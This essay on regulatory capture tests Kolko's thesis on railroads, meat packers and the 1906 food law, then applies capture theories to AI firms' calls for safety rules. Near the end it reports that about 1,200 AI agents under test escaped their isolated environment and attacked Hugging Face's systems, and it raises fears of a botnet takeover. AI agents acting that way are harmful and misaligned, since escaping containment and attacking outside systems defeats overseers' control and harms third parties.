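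The choice of the *Wabash* ruling is also a problem because the ruling stripped the states of power over interstate rates, which helped railroads whether or not Congress acted. Poole and Rosenthal think the floor debates show that some federal law was coming anyway, and Kolko thought so too. If investors agreed, part of the rise in railroad shares reflects relief from state regulation rather than the expected effects of the federal Act. Coal companies had no such reason to gain, but their shares rose as well, so investors were probably also responding to the prospect of federal legislation.

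A separate event study, Prager's *Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation* (1989), found support for Kolko. The Act raised railroad share prices significantly, and the court decisions of the 1890s that severely restricted the commission's powers lowered them. The second finding is more striking, because investors are unlikely to have marked down the railroads for losing a regulator they thought was hurting them. That finding is in tension with the 1990 result on the commission's early rulings. Investors may have disliked a strict reading of one clause while valuing a commission that could hold rates steady, but neither study establishes this.

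Binder (1985), in *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data*, applied the event-study method to twenty major regulatory changes since 1887 and found that it had little ability to detect any effect, because investors had usually anticipated the formal announcement. A null result is therefore very weak evidence that a regulation had no effect, and the western railroads may have gained from the Act even though their shares hardly moved. The clear gains that two separate studies found for at least some railroads are harder to dismiss.

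### The railroads after 1906

Share prices in 1887 show only what investors expected. Albro Martin's *Enterprise Denied* (1971) examines how regulation later affected the railroads and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Kolko's. The Hepburn Act of 1906 let the commission set maximum rates, and an Act of 1910 let it suspend any increase while it heard objections. As costs rose, the commission repeatedly refused to let the railroads raise rates to match. Martin argues that this slowly ruined their credit.

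Schiffman (2001), in *Political-Legal Institutions and the Railroad Financing Mix, 1885-1929*, sets out Martin's case and adds figures. Between 1910 and 1916, the general price level rose by 4.8 per cent a year while average railroad rates fell by about a third of one per cent a year. The railroads paid for a third of their growth out of retained profits between 1898 and 1906, but only 18 per cent between 1906 and 1914. By June 1916, bankrupt companies operated nearly 15 per cent of the country's track, the highest share in twenty years.

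Kolko cited dividends as proof that regulation benefited the railroads. The share of railroad stock paying a dividend rose from 39 per cent in 1888 to 67 per cent in 1910, and the average dividend rose from 2.1 to 5 per cent. Schiffman points out that Kolko's figures end in 1910. By 1915 only 58 per cent of the stock paid a dividend, and the average was below 3.7 per cent.

Regulation was not the only cause of the dividend cuts, which a Wall Street magazine in 1914 blamed on floods, droughts, new wage agreements, more expensive supplies and the cost of safety equipment. Schiffman tried to isolate the commission's effect by estimating what the railroads would have earned if it had tied their rates to the cost of living from 1911. He put their 1915 profits at about $706 million, twice the actual figure. This is probably too high, because he assumed that profit would rise with revenue as it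 had in 1890–1910. Much of the revenue growth in those years came from more traffic, whereas the added revenue in his estimate would only have kept up with inflation. The estimate also implies that profits would have grown more than two and a half times in 1916 alone. But a smaller loss would still damage Kolko's argument.

Martin also explained that railroad men kept praising the commission because they hoped to win the next rate case and because state regulators were far worse. The commissioners spoke warmly of the railroads' needs but granted them little. Kolko treated friendly words as evidence of a shared purpose. But a company that depends on a regulator will speak politely of it whether or not they share a purpose, so the regulator's rate decisions are better evidence than the company's praise.

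Prager and Martin can both be right. The railroads may have profited from a commission that could police rate-cutting but could not hold rates down, and then lost when Congress gave it the power to limit them. If so, whether they gained from federal regulation depends on the year measured.

### Packers and other people's bills

Historians and economists agree that the big Chicago meat packers lobbied hard over inspection, but disagree about whether they were asking for a law or defending themselves against one.

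Libecap (1991), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, linked the Meat Inspection Act of 1891 to the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, arguing that both partly reflected the fears of the packers' opponents. Local slaughterhouses were losing customers to cheap refrigerated beef from Chicago, and farmers worried about the power of the few large firms that bought their livestock. Law and Libecap (2004), in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, acknowledge that the packers also supported the 1891 Act, to help their exports. So Kolko was right about the packers' motive in 1891 but left out much of the demand for the law.

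Newman (2024), in *Playing the Defense*, tells the fullest version of this story. Newman is a fellow of the libertarian Mises Institute and is sympathetic to Kolko, but he thinks Kolko mistook the packers' position. In his account, the packers' rivals sought regulation first. In 1889 local butchers lobbied twenty state legislatures to require live-animal inspection for meat from other states, which would have shut out beef slaughtered in Chicago. Farmers had already obtained a federal tax of two cents a pound on margarine, which the packers made. Veterinarians wanted a federal bureau that would employ them. The packers' allies fought the bill that created one in 1884, calling the veterinarians "unscrupulous office-seekers", and won an exemption for one cattle disease.

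In 1890 a Senate bill proposed to inspect meat at the port of export and to require that salted pork spend sixty days in salt, which would have forced the packers to change how they worked. Armour & Co. sent William Campbell, a former state senator, to Washington, and he got the inspections moved to Chicago and limited to meat for countries that demanded them. The *Chicago Tribune* reported that the packers found the result entirely satisfactory. It did not satisfy Germany and other countries, and Congress passed the stronger Act in March 1891.

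Newman calls this defensive lobbying, in which a firm rewrites someone else's hostile bill in its own favour. The resulting law may look the same as one the firm had asked for, so the fact that a law favours large firms is little evidence of who proposed it.

Newman sets a two-part test for proving cronyism, his term for government favours to special interests at the public's expense. A historian must show that a group lobbied for a rule in order to benefit itself, and that the rule, once in effect, did benefit the group and harm society. The test is close to Carpenter and Moss's standard, but it also requires an actual gain.

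The 1906 Act clearly meets the first part of the test. By then *The Jungle* had cut into meat sales, and Senator Beveridge's bill would have made the packers pay for inspection. Louis Swift, who ran one of the big firms, and Thomas Wilson, the general manager of another, worked with two friendly congressmen on a replacement bill. Wilson told the House committee that the packers had no objection to any number of inspectors "provided we do not have to pay for them". He also complained that smaller firms had a "tremendous advantage" because no inspector condemned their diseased animals. Newman concludes that the packers never lobbied for a government-enforced cartel, although Kolko implied they had. Reformers had proposed the law, and the packers approved of it only after changing it.

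The evidence that the large packers gained from the Meat Inspection Act is weaker than it first appears. Newman's count, taken from a trade journal, shows the number of packers selling across state lines falling from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910. But the broader count that Kolko used shows the number of companies growing by about half in the decade to 1909. Both can be true if many small packers stopped selling across state lines but kept selling within their own states, where the Act did not apply. The Agriculture Department did order firms too small to justify an inspector to stop interstate sales, so the Act surely caused some of the decline. Armour's profits rose from 6 per cent of its net worth in 1906 to over 9 per cent in 1910, but 1906 was the year of the scandal, so starting there exaggerates the gain. The much larger profits of 1917 were mostly due to the war.

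The most contested question is whether the Act harmed the public. Newman argues that thorough cooking made most diseased meat safe, that Americans rarely ate meat raw, and that inspectors destroyed a great deal of usable food. The trade estimated that the law added three to five cents a pound, about a quarter of the price. A panel of doctors and veterinarians reviewed the rules and agreed that several could be relaxed without endangering consumers.

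Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode, in *Arresting Contagion* (2015), read the same laws as public-interest legislation. Disease spread easily through crowded stockyards, and one rancher's sick animals could infect other ranchers' herds. They had reported in 2004 that bovine tuberculosis was a growing threat to human health. Some of the facts in Newman's article, several of which he takes from their book, support their case. The Chicago packers sold pork infected with trichinosis, and in the 1890s they secretly tried to sell condemned carcasses in the United States, until the secretary of agriculture persuaded Congress to penalise it. Buyers could not have detected such meat themselves. Newman replies that home freezers and local slaughterhouses would in time have reduced the danger without inspection, but those came decades too late to protect people buying beef in 1906.

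Newman also attributes selfish motives to the reformers without enough evidence. He writes that the two officials Roosevelt sent to Chicago realised they could further their careers by telling him what he wanted to hear, but he shows only that they sympathised with Sinclair. Carpenter and Moss object to this kind of inference when critics make it about companies, and the same objection applies when it is made about reformers.

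### Three theories of the Pure Food and Drugs Act

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 allows a more formal test, and Law and Libecap compared three explanations for it. In the public-interest explanation, shoppers could no longer judge factory-made food and drugs and wanted experts to do it for them. In the capture explanation, producers wanted the law to hurt their competitors. In the third, officials and journalists played the leading part. Harvey Wiley, who headed the Agriculture Department's Bureau of Chemistry, stood to gain a larger agency, and the magazines that exposed adulterated food and dangerous medicines stood to gain readers.

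Producers had been asking for federal law. A Chicago wholesaler told a Senate committee that a company needed a lawyer in each state to keep up with the rules. But producers also blocked one another for years. Makers of cream-of-tartar baking powder wanted a law that would handicap the cheaper alum kind, and alum producers fought any such wording. Hog farmers wanted rules against lard mixed with cottonseed oil, and the cottonseed interests stopped their bill in the House in 1892. Kolko treated disputes like these as haggling over details, but they prevented any federal law for more than a decade.

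Law and Libecap then looked at two Senate votes, one in March 1903 on whether to take up a food and drugs bill and one in February 1906 on a very similar bill that became the Act. Between the votes, in autumn 1905, *Collier's* magazine ran Samuel Hopkins Adams's exposé of patent medicines, many of which contained alcohol or opiates. For each vote, they estimated how the industries and reform groups in a senator's state affected his chance of voting yes.

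In 1903, senators from states that made a lot of patent medicine, or that made blended whiskey, were significantly more likely to vote no. Senators from states that made straight whiskey, the older and more expensive product, were more likely to vote yes. The strength of the temperance movement, a proxy for reform groups generally, had no significant effect. By 1906, the patent-medicine and blended-whiskey effects were no longer statistically significant, the straight-whiskey effect remained, and the temperance effect had become large and significant. Doctors, who competed with patent medicines, now had a weak positive effect too. In Law and Libecap's sample, the share of yes votes rose from 32 per cent in 1903 to 71 per cent in 1906.

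They conclude that each theory is partly right. Some producers wanted to hurt their rivals and reformers wanted honest labels, but neither group could get a law passed until the press made opposing one politically risky. The timing supports this conclusion, but they compare only two votes, one of them procedural, and other things changed between 1903 and 1906, including how hard Roosevelt pressed his party. Their whiskey result also depends on a handful of senators, because they count only three states as producers of blended whiskey and four as producers of straight whiskey.

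The Act's enforcement fits the capture theory even less well. Wiley at first favoured straight whiskey and foods without preservatives, as their producers had hoped. After he resigned, professional officials with no close ties to those industries ran the bureau, and the producers' advantage did not last. The reformers did not get what they wanted either. From 1912 the government had to prove that a medicine's maker intended fraud, and the medicine trade, which had outraged the public, largely escaped control. Consumers gained mostly because the bureau certified products and gave manufacturers technical advice on quality, which nobody had campaigned for. Law and Libecap think that, of the groups that lobbied, perhaps only the bureau gained anything lasting, and it stayed small until the late 1930s.

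### Which claims survive

Kolko's critics have weakened his claim that business started these laws more than his claim that business shaped them.

| Law | Did the leading firms start it? | Did they shape it? | Did they gain from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate Commerce Act, 1887 | No | In part: they got a commission but lost on pools | Probably at first, for some railroads; not after about 1910 |
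| Meat Inspection Act, 1891 | In part, along with foreign governments and local rivals | Yes | Yes, mainly in exports |
| Meat Inspection Act, 1906 | No | Yes | Probably, by an uncertain amount |
| Pure Food and Drugs Act, 1906 | In part, but they could not pass it | In part | Not the producers who had sought it |

The 1891 Act is the best case for Kolko on all three counts. Armour invited a government scientist to inspect his hogs in 1883, and a lobbyist for the packers asked for voluntary export inspection the next year. Meat exports rose from $59 million in 1889 to $114 million in 1900. But the packers asked for inspection only after European governments had banned their pork, and inspectors then condemned more of their animals than the packers had expected.

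Gains are the hardest of the three to predict, for firms as well as historians. The railroads benefited from a law they had fought but did badly under the commission they had preferred. The straight-whiskey distillers got the law they wanted, then lost the official who favoured them. Influencing the text of a law did not give firms lasting influence over the people who enforced it.

None of the four laws is a clear case of capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. The 1906 meat Act comes closest, because the record shows both what the packers intended and what they changed. They moved the cost of inspection from their customers to taxpayers and kept dates off the cans. But the Act still extended inspection to far more meat than before. Unless Newman is right that the inspection was mostly waste, this was at most weak capture, and the public was better off with the packers' version than with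 no law.

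## How a rule can profit the firms it binds

In the 1970s economists at the University of Chicago turned Kolko's suspicion about particular laws into a general theory of why industries want regulation and why politicians provide it. Later work in this tradition explains how a firm can profit from a rule that costs it money. Critics suspect that AI companies asking for safety laws stand to profit in this way.

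### A market for regulation

The state can coerce people in ways no company can, by taxing them or forbidding them to trade. Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) treated this power as a good that industries demand and political parties supply. An industry may want four things from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products, and prices fixed by law.

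Stigler thought that any industry with enough political power would seek to control entry, and used the American quota on imported oil to show why. The quota cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, but he estimated that the industry would have been as well off with $2.5 billion in cash. However, existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new firm that entered to claim it. Airlines and trucking seemed to follow the same pattern. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not approved a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, and the number of licensed interstate truckers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to under 16,000 in 1959, although freight traffic grew enormously.

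The theory also has to explain why consumers lose even though they outnumber refiners. The oil quota cost each American about $25 a year, too little to make it worth studying the policy, let alone organising against it. Each refiner had a lot at stake. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the idea that compact groups organise more easily than large, scattered ones. Elections don't correct the imbalance, because voters choose representatives, not oil policies. A politician who refuses favours to ten industries makes ten determined enemies, and the mild gratitude of everyone else isn't enough to win office. Parties need votes and money, and a well-organised industry can offer both.

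Stigler also described limits on what an industry can get from regulation. Official procedures are slow and expensive, and outsiders gain a say in how the industry is run. Small firms gain influence, because politicians consider the number of firms and votes as well as sales. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 per cent. This advantage for small firms fits poorly with the usual complaint about AI, that the largest companies use regulation against the smallest. Stigler's theory mainly explains how an industry shuts out newcomers, and it predicts that small firms already in the industry will do fairly well.

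Stigler's own tests were modest. In the early 1930s, states set looser weight limits on trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where railroads carried freight over longer distances and so had less to fear from trucks. These factors explained about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. But the limits regulated trucking and benefited the railroads, so the test shows firms getting a rule imposed on a competitor, not acquiring one for their own industry. Stigler also tried to predict when states began licensing eleven occupations from each occupation's size and concentration in cities. Nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant, all in the expected direction, but many of the others had the wrong sign, and he admitted that the results were "not robust".

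Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, called the economists' version of capture the most promising theory but found significant weaknesses in its reasoning and evidence. A ProMarket retrospective fifty years after Stigler's article lists five core weaknesses, the first being that Stigler "overclaims".

A more recent event study also casts doubt on the idea that regulation generally benefits the regulated. Donald Trump's surprise election in 2016 led investors to expect lighter regulation. *Impact of Regulations on Firm Value* (2023) finds that over the next ten trading days, shares in the most regulated American firms gained about 4 per cent more than shares in the least regulated. If regulation mostly served the firms it covered, the news should have hurt them. The study attributes the gains partly to high-growth firms, which it finds are harmed most by regulation, but it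 also finds that regulation lets incumbents earn more by reducing competition. Investors could also have been reacting to expected changes in tax or trade policy, although the study reports that the firms' later results were consistent with its explanation.

### Why an industry seldom gets everything

In 1976 Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, gave Stigler's politician a more realistic problem. The politician wants support from the industry, which rises with its profits, and from voters, which falls as the price they pay goes up. The politician therefore keeps raising the regulated price until

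votes' worth of support lost from one more dollar on the price = (support gained per dollar of industry profit) × (extra profit from one more dollar on the price)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a product costs $20 to make and that customers buy 100 units minus one for every dollar of the price. Competition would hold the price at $20, with no profit. A monopolist would charge $60 and earn $1,600. Cutting the price from $60 to $50 would lower the industry's profit by only $100, and voters would notice the $10 saving, so the politician can please them at small cost to the industry. Near $20, the politician gains support by raising the price, because the first extra dollar brings the industry $79 of profit and annoys each customer only slightly. If each extra dollar on the price loses the politician as much support as $40 of profit would win, the politician will set the price at $40,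 where the industry earns $1,200.

A politician who needs any support from consumers will therefore set a price below the monopoly level, and one who needs the industry's support will usually set it above the competitive level. Capture in this model is normally partial. Peltzman's theory also predicts that regulation will be most common in very competitive industries, where producers have much to gain from it, and in those close to monopoly, where consumers do.

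No AI bill sets prices, so the model applies to AI safety only by analogy. A legislator may choose how strict a testing requirement should be by weighing the companies' costs against the public's fear of an accident. By the same reasoning, the requirement would be weaker than voters want and stricter than the companies want. But a legislator who cared only about the public interest could reach the same compromise if they thought the costs and the risks both mattered. A rule between the two extremes is therefore weak evidence for or against industry capture.

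Peltzman later took a less absolute view than Stigler's. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports his point that rules which do good on balance can still weaken competition. Proving to the Food and Drug Administration that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large established firms can bear the cost far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but its costs led many smaller banks to leave the business.

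### Raising rivals' costs

Stigler explained what an industry gains by keeping others out. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983), a paper on antitrust law, explains why one firm might want a rule that binds its whole industry, itself included. It compares raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss to drive out a small one. The predator loses money quickly and may never recover it. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit at once, even if the rivals stay in business, because rivals with higher costs sell less. Salop and Scheffman name product standards and government regulation among the ways to do this, and note that a mandatory standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

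In their model, one dominant firm sets the price and many small rivals sell as much as they profitably can at that price. When the rivals' costs rise, they cut output, and the dominant firm can charge more for the amount it was already selling. The strategy is profitable if that price increase exceeds the rise in the dominant firm's own average cost. The size of the increase is

price increase = rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ [1 + D ÷ (S × (1 − m))]

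If a dominant firm has 60 per cent of the market, a rule that adds a dollar to its rivals' marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) might raise the price by 50 cents. The firm then gains as long as its own average cost rises by less than that. This example uses invented values of 0.4 for how strongly customers cut their purchases when the price rises and 1 for how strongly the rivals' output responds to price. With the same values and 90 per cent of the market, the price rises by only 20 cents, because the rivals sell too little for their cutbacks to matter much. The most dominant firms, which critics worry about most, may therefore have the least to gain.

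The formula applies only to costs that grow with output. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on these variable costs. But much of the cost of a safety rule, such as writing a compliance plan or hiring an auditor, is about the same however many customers a company serves. Such a fixed cost gives a surviving rival no reason to sell less or charge more, so it helps the incumbent mainly if it makes rivals close or stops new ones from starting.

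Even then the gain may be too small. In an invented example, an incumbent has revenue of $1,000 million a year and an entrant has $50 million. Both keep 20 per cent of revenue as profit, and a new rule costs each $20 million a year.

| $ million a year (invented) | Incumbent | Entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,000 | 50 |
| Profit before the rule | 200 | 10 |
| Profit after paying for the rule | 180 | −10 |
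| Profit after the entrant closes and the incumbent wins $30 million of its sales | 186 | none |

The rule costs the incumbent 2 per cent of its revenue and the entrant 40 per cent, so the entrant closes. The incumbent picks up $30 million of sales, but these bring only $6 million of profit, which leaves it $14 million worse off than before the rule. To break even, it would have to raise its prices by about 1.4 per cent without losing customers.

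Whether the incumbent can raise its price even that much depends on whether other large firms remain. The rule has not raised their cost of serving another customer, so they can still undercut the incumbent, and they would also compete for the entrant's customers. If three incumbents each paid $20 million and split the $30 million of sales equally, each would gain $2 million of profit from the entrant's closure but lose $18 million overall.

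However, the example's assumptions may understate what the incumbent gains from the rule. It gives the new sales the same 20 per cent margin as the old ones, although a company whose costs are mostly fixed may keep far more of each additional dollar. At a margin of two-thirds, the $30 million of new sales would cover the cost of the rule. The example also ignores the entrant's growth. If the entrant would otherwise have grown to take $100 million of the incumbent's sales every year, stopping it would be worth $20 million a year in profit at the 20 per cent margin, the same as the cost of the rule.

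The rule's cost to the incumbent matters most. If the incumbent already does everything the rule requires, the rule costs it nothing and it gains the full $6 million. It still comes out ahead if complying costs it less than $6 million. So a company that asks the government to require its existing practices has a much stronger commercial motive than one that asks for something new and expensive. It may also have a more innocent motive, if it adopted those practices because it thinks them necessary.

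A firm may also back a rule because it expects a worse one otherwise. If the likely alternative costs $40 million, supporting the $20 million rule saves the incumbent $20 million, whatever happens to the entrant. Newman found this kind of defensive lobbying among the Chicago packers.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Firms rarely win a rule by saying that it will hurt their competitors, so they benefit from allies with better reasons. Bruce Yandle noticed this after he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976, a federal body that reviewed proposed regulations. He had expected to teach regulators economics, but he found that many already knew it. He also found that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and were sometimes afraid he would get rid of them.

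Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), illustrated this with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support the laws for moral reasons, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they remove the legal competition for a day. The two groups need not meet or agree on anything else. The Baptists give politicians a public reason to pass the law both groups want.

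In Yandle's account, regulators also have interests of their own. They want to avoid mistakes, keep enforcement simple and stay out of trouble with legislators, so they prefer uniform rules even when these are wasteful. For example, petrochemical plants had to cut emissions at every smokestack by the same percentage, although a target for the whole plant would have achieved the same reduction at much lower cost. Uniform rules look fair, but when they impose the same fixed cost on every firm, that cost falls hardest on the smallest, as in the two-firm example.

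The theory is popular, perhaps because it can be applied to almost anything. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called it "perhaps novel but crude" and noted that others had used it to explain subjects as different as antitrust and the North American Free Trade Agreement. Yandle has since applied it to AI in *Reason* magazine.

The bootleggers and Baptists theory is easy to misuse. The Baptists can be right about alcohol even though bootleggers profit from Sunday closing, and the theory does not establish which group got the law passed. The firms that stood to profit from the 1906 food and drugs law could do very little without the reformers who supported it on moral grounds.

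### Capture through information

These theories all assume that somebody wants to bend a rule. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes a form of capture that can happen without any such intention, even to officials determined to resist the industry. She studies informal rulemaking, in which an American agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and must consider all of them.

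Courts limit how much parties can submit by capping the length of appeal briefs and excluding evidence that wastes time. Wagner points out that rulemaking has almost no such limits, and that court decisions encourage participants to submit too much. An industry can keep sending technical studies, memoranda and petitions for as long as a rulemaking lasts. Public interest groups must read all of this to respond, and they struggle to raise money for disputes too technical for donors to follow. Many drop out, leaving the agency with a record that comes mostly from one side, which is also the only side likely to sue. Tired officials may be relieved when the industry offers to draft the rule itself.

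Carpenter and Moss's strict definition of capture requires intent, so it would often exclude Wagner's "information capture", which can occur without it, even though the public could be just as badly off. This seems to be a weakness in the definition, although dropping the intent requirement would make capture even easier to allege.

The theory is a plausible worry for AI, but the first direct evidence gives it little support. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected comments on 40 AI-related requests and proposals from ten federal agencies, and analysed the evidence cited in 2,664 of the longer ones. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone do not appear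 to be a means of information capture.

The finding is narrow because the study compares comments of equal length, which removes the differences in volume that are central to Wagner's argument. A citation count also misses technical claims that a company makes from its own unpublished data, meetings before an agency publishes a proposal, and threats of litigation afterwards. The study does show that, at least in the formal record on AI, companies are not the only commenters who provide evidence.

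### Too early or too late

A regulator can learn what a new technology does only by seeing people use it. Callander's *Regulating AI* (2025) describes the result as a race between policymakers, who need time to learn which rules would be best, and an industry whose political power grows with its sales. By the time policymakers know what to do, the industry may be strong enough to stop them.

In this account, an industry's political influence depends on how many votes its firms and suppliers can deliver, how much public sympathy and money it has, and whether its voters live in places that decide elections, so sales do not translate directly into power. Callander notes that cryptocurrency companies became the largest political contributors of the 2024 American election cycle, which shows how fast the money can arrive. His argument has no formal model, and he does not estimate how quickly either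 side of the race is moving.

The first firms to enter a market are also the first to get involved in politics, and Callander expects them to lobby for technical standards that suit their own approach. Later firms may then copy that approach, even if they have a better one, so that the leaders cannot use the difference against them. He regards the resulting lock-in as pure waste from rent-seeking, which means pursuing income through government favour rather than better products.

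Like Callander, Dickinson expects incumbents to shape technology law, but he thinks legislators should wait. He argues that those who act early must guess how a technology will develop and may fix its first designs in law, so he would rather rely on general laws against fraud and injury until a real gap appears. Callander worries that waiting gives the industry time to prevent any later rule. They disagree mainly about whether it is harder for legislators to correct a mistake or to overcome a powerful industry. Both could be right about different technologies, and neither provides a measurement that would settle the question for AI.

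Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, formally model a regulator who must decide whether to allow an innovation that could cause harm. The firms know how good their new products are, but the regulator does not. Each firm lobbies for whatever would earn it the most money. One firm, the incumbent, already profits from the existing market, and the best new product would take the whole new market.

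Entrants earn nothing unless the regulator approves the innovation, so they have no reason to admit that it is dangerous, and the regulator learns almost nothing from their advice. The incumbent has something to lose, so if it recommends approval, its own new product must be better than the existing one, and the regulator can believe the recommendation. A sensible regulator who wants only the public good therefore listens to the incumbent.

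The incumbent keeps quiet about good innovations when a rival would win the market for them. If each of n firms is equally likely to have the best new product, the incumbent will recommend approval at most one time in n. The regulator therefore approves fewer innovations as the number of firms grows, and if she cares mainly about avoiding harm, the chance of approval falls towards zero.

Callander and Li illustrate this with FM radio. In the 1930s RCA, which dominated broadcasting, told the Federal Communications Commission that FM would interfere with AM stations and with television. The commission could not test these claims but restricted FM heavily, which delayed its wide use for well over a decade. RCA was able to profit from FM when it finally spread. Callander and Li stress that their explanation requires neither corruption nor capture. But it involves a firm steering policy to its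 own benefit at the public's expense, which may well meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, since that definition concerns the industry's conduct and can apply even when the regulator is honest, as it was here.

### Protection without capture

Daniel Carpenter, who later wrote the strict definition with Moss, had already made a stronger version of this objection in his 2004 article "Protection without Capture". He used the approval of new drugs as his model. The FDA learns about a drug as evidence accumulates, and must decide when it knows enough. It worries that approving a dangerous drug would damage its reputation, but it also responds to pressure from patients who want treatment.

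When the first drug for a disease comes up for approval, patients have no alternative and delay harms them. By the time the fifth arrives, they have four others, so the agency loses much less by waiting for more evidence. Earlier products therefore tend to be approved faster than later ones, which protects their makers from competition for a time. The results look as if the agency favours established firms, although in this model the firms have no influence over it.

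Capture and Carpenter's explanation make different predictions. If Carpenter is right, whichever firm came first should have the advantage, even if it never lobbied, and the advantage should be greatest where the public already has good alternatives. If firms have captured the regulator, those that make more political effort should gain more, and rules should change after firms ask for changes.

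## Do AI developers seek safety rules to keep rivals out?

Carpenter's explanation covers firms that did nothing to obtain their advantage, but the leading AI developers have publicly asked for regulation, beginning with Altman's testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He proposed a federal agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability, withdraw the licences of developers that broke its safety standards, and require independent audits. Licensing is the most direct form of what Stigler called control over entry, because a company without a licence may not compete. Altman also said that the rules should leave room for small companies and independent researchers. Christina Montgomery of IBM, a much older incumbent, testified beside him and preferred to regulate particular uses of AI instead.

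Developers of open models, which anyone can download, run and modify, objected strongly. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, compared a licence to train a model to a licence to write code. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used Yandle's theory in an essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that the bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved AI suppliers, protected from start-ups and open models. That October Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying".

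These critics had interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, Ng ran a fund that did the same, and Meta was giving its own models away. They mostly cited the companies' motive as evidence, which falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's standard. Congress never created the agency, so the proposal was at most an attempt at capture. Altman dropped it, and in May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

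Andreessen later gave a different account, in which government officials wanted a protected industry. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) quotes him as saying that Biden administration officials had told him AI would be a matter of "two or three big companies" working closely with the government, and that he should not fund AI start-ups. This is one participant's recollection of what officials wanted, and it does not cover what companies had requested.

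### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei has asked for regulation more consistently than Altman. In July 2023 he recommended a "testing and auditing regime" to the Senate Judiciary Committee, as The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* notes. In June 2026 he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was advancing far faster than political institutions could respond. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted the government to have the power to stop dangerous models.

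On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which had sped up progress since about the summer. The second was that in July, some 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their isolated environment, and hundreds of them had attacked Hugging Face's systems. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

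His plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would let outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this immediately and asked governments to make its competitors do the same. Frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models throughout but take enough time to make each one safe. Altman promised to bring evaluators into OpenAI, and Musk replied "Dario is right", though Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

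The fiercest reply came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and formerly President Trump's chief AI adviser, who now chairs the president's council of science advisers. In August 2026 he called the proposed industry regulator a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He expected every new model to wait for a test while China caught up. In October 2025 he had accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", a charge that Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts with approval.

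In a post on 13 September, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks told Amodei and Altman to go ahead and slow down. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier and, by their own account, a growing lead, so they needed nobody's permission. He said they did not need an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", an approval process that replaced product liability, or evaluators to police competitors far behind them. He also argued that slowing down would be good business, because customers wanted predictable models and a damaging cyberattack could expose the companies to enormous lawsuits. If they refused to slow down without the regulation they preferred, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

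Sacks's challenge is a fair test of sincerity only if the two companies are so far ahead that they would lose little by slowing down. A few weeks earlier, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson had described a much more competitive market. In Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), he called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious", pointed to near-weekly releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling. The critics need to choose between these accounts, because companies far enough ahead to slow down alone have few close rivals to exclude, and companies with many close rivals could lose their place if they slowed down alone.

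The "DMV" complaint has a similar problem. A testing queue would delay the leading companies, because they release the most models.

### Packers, airlines and railroads

Critics often treat the history of regulation as direct evidence about AI. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* opens with *The Jungle* and the Meat Inspection Act of 1906, cites Newman's research on the meatpackers, and says that large AI companies are likewise seeking rules that smaller firms cannot afford to follow.

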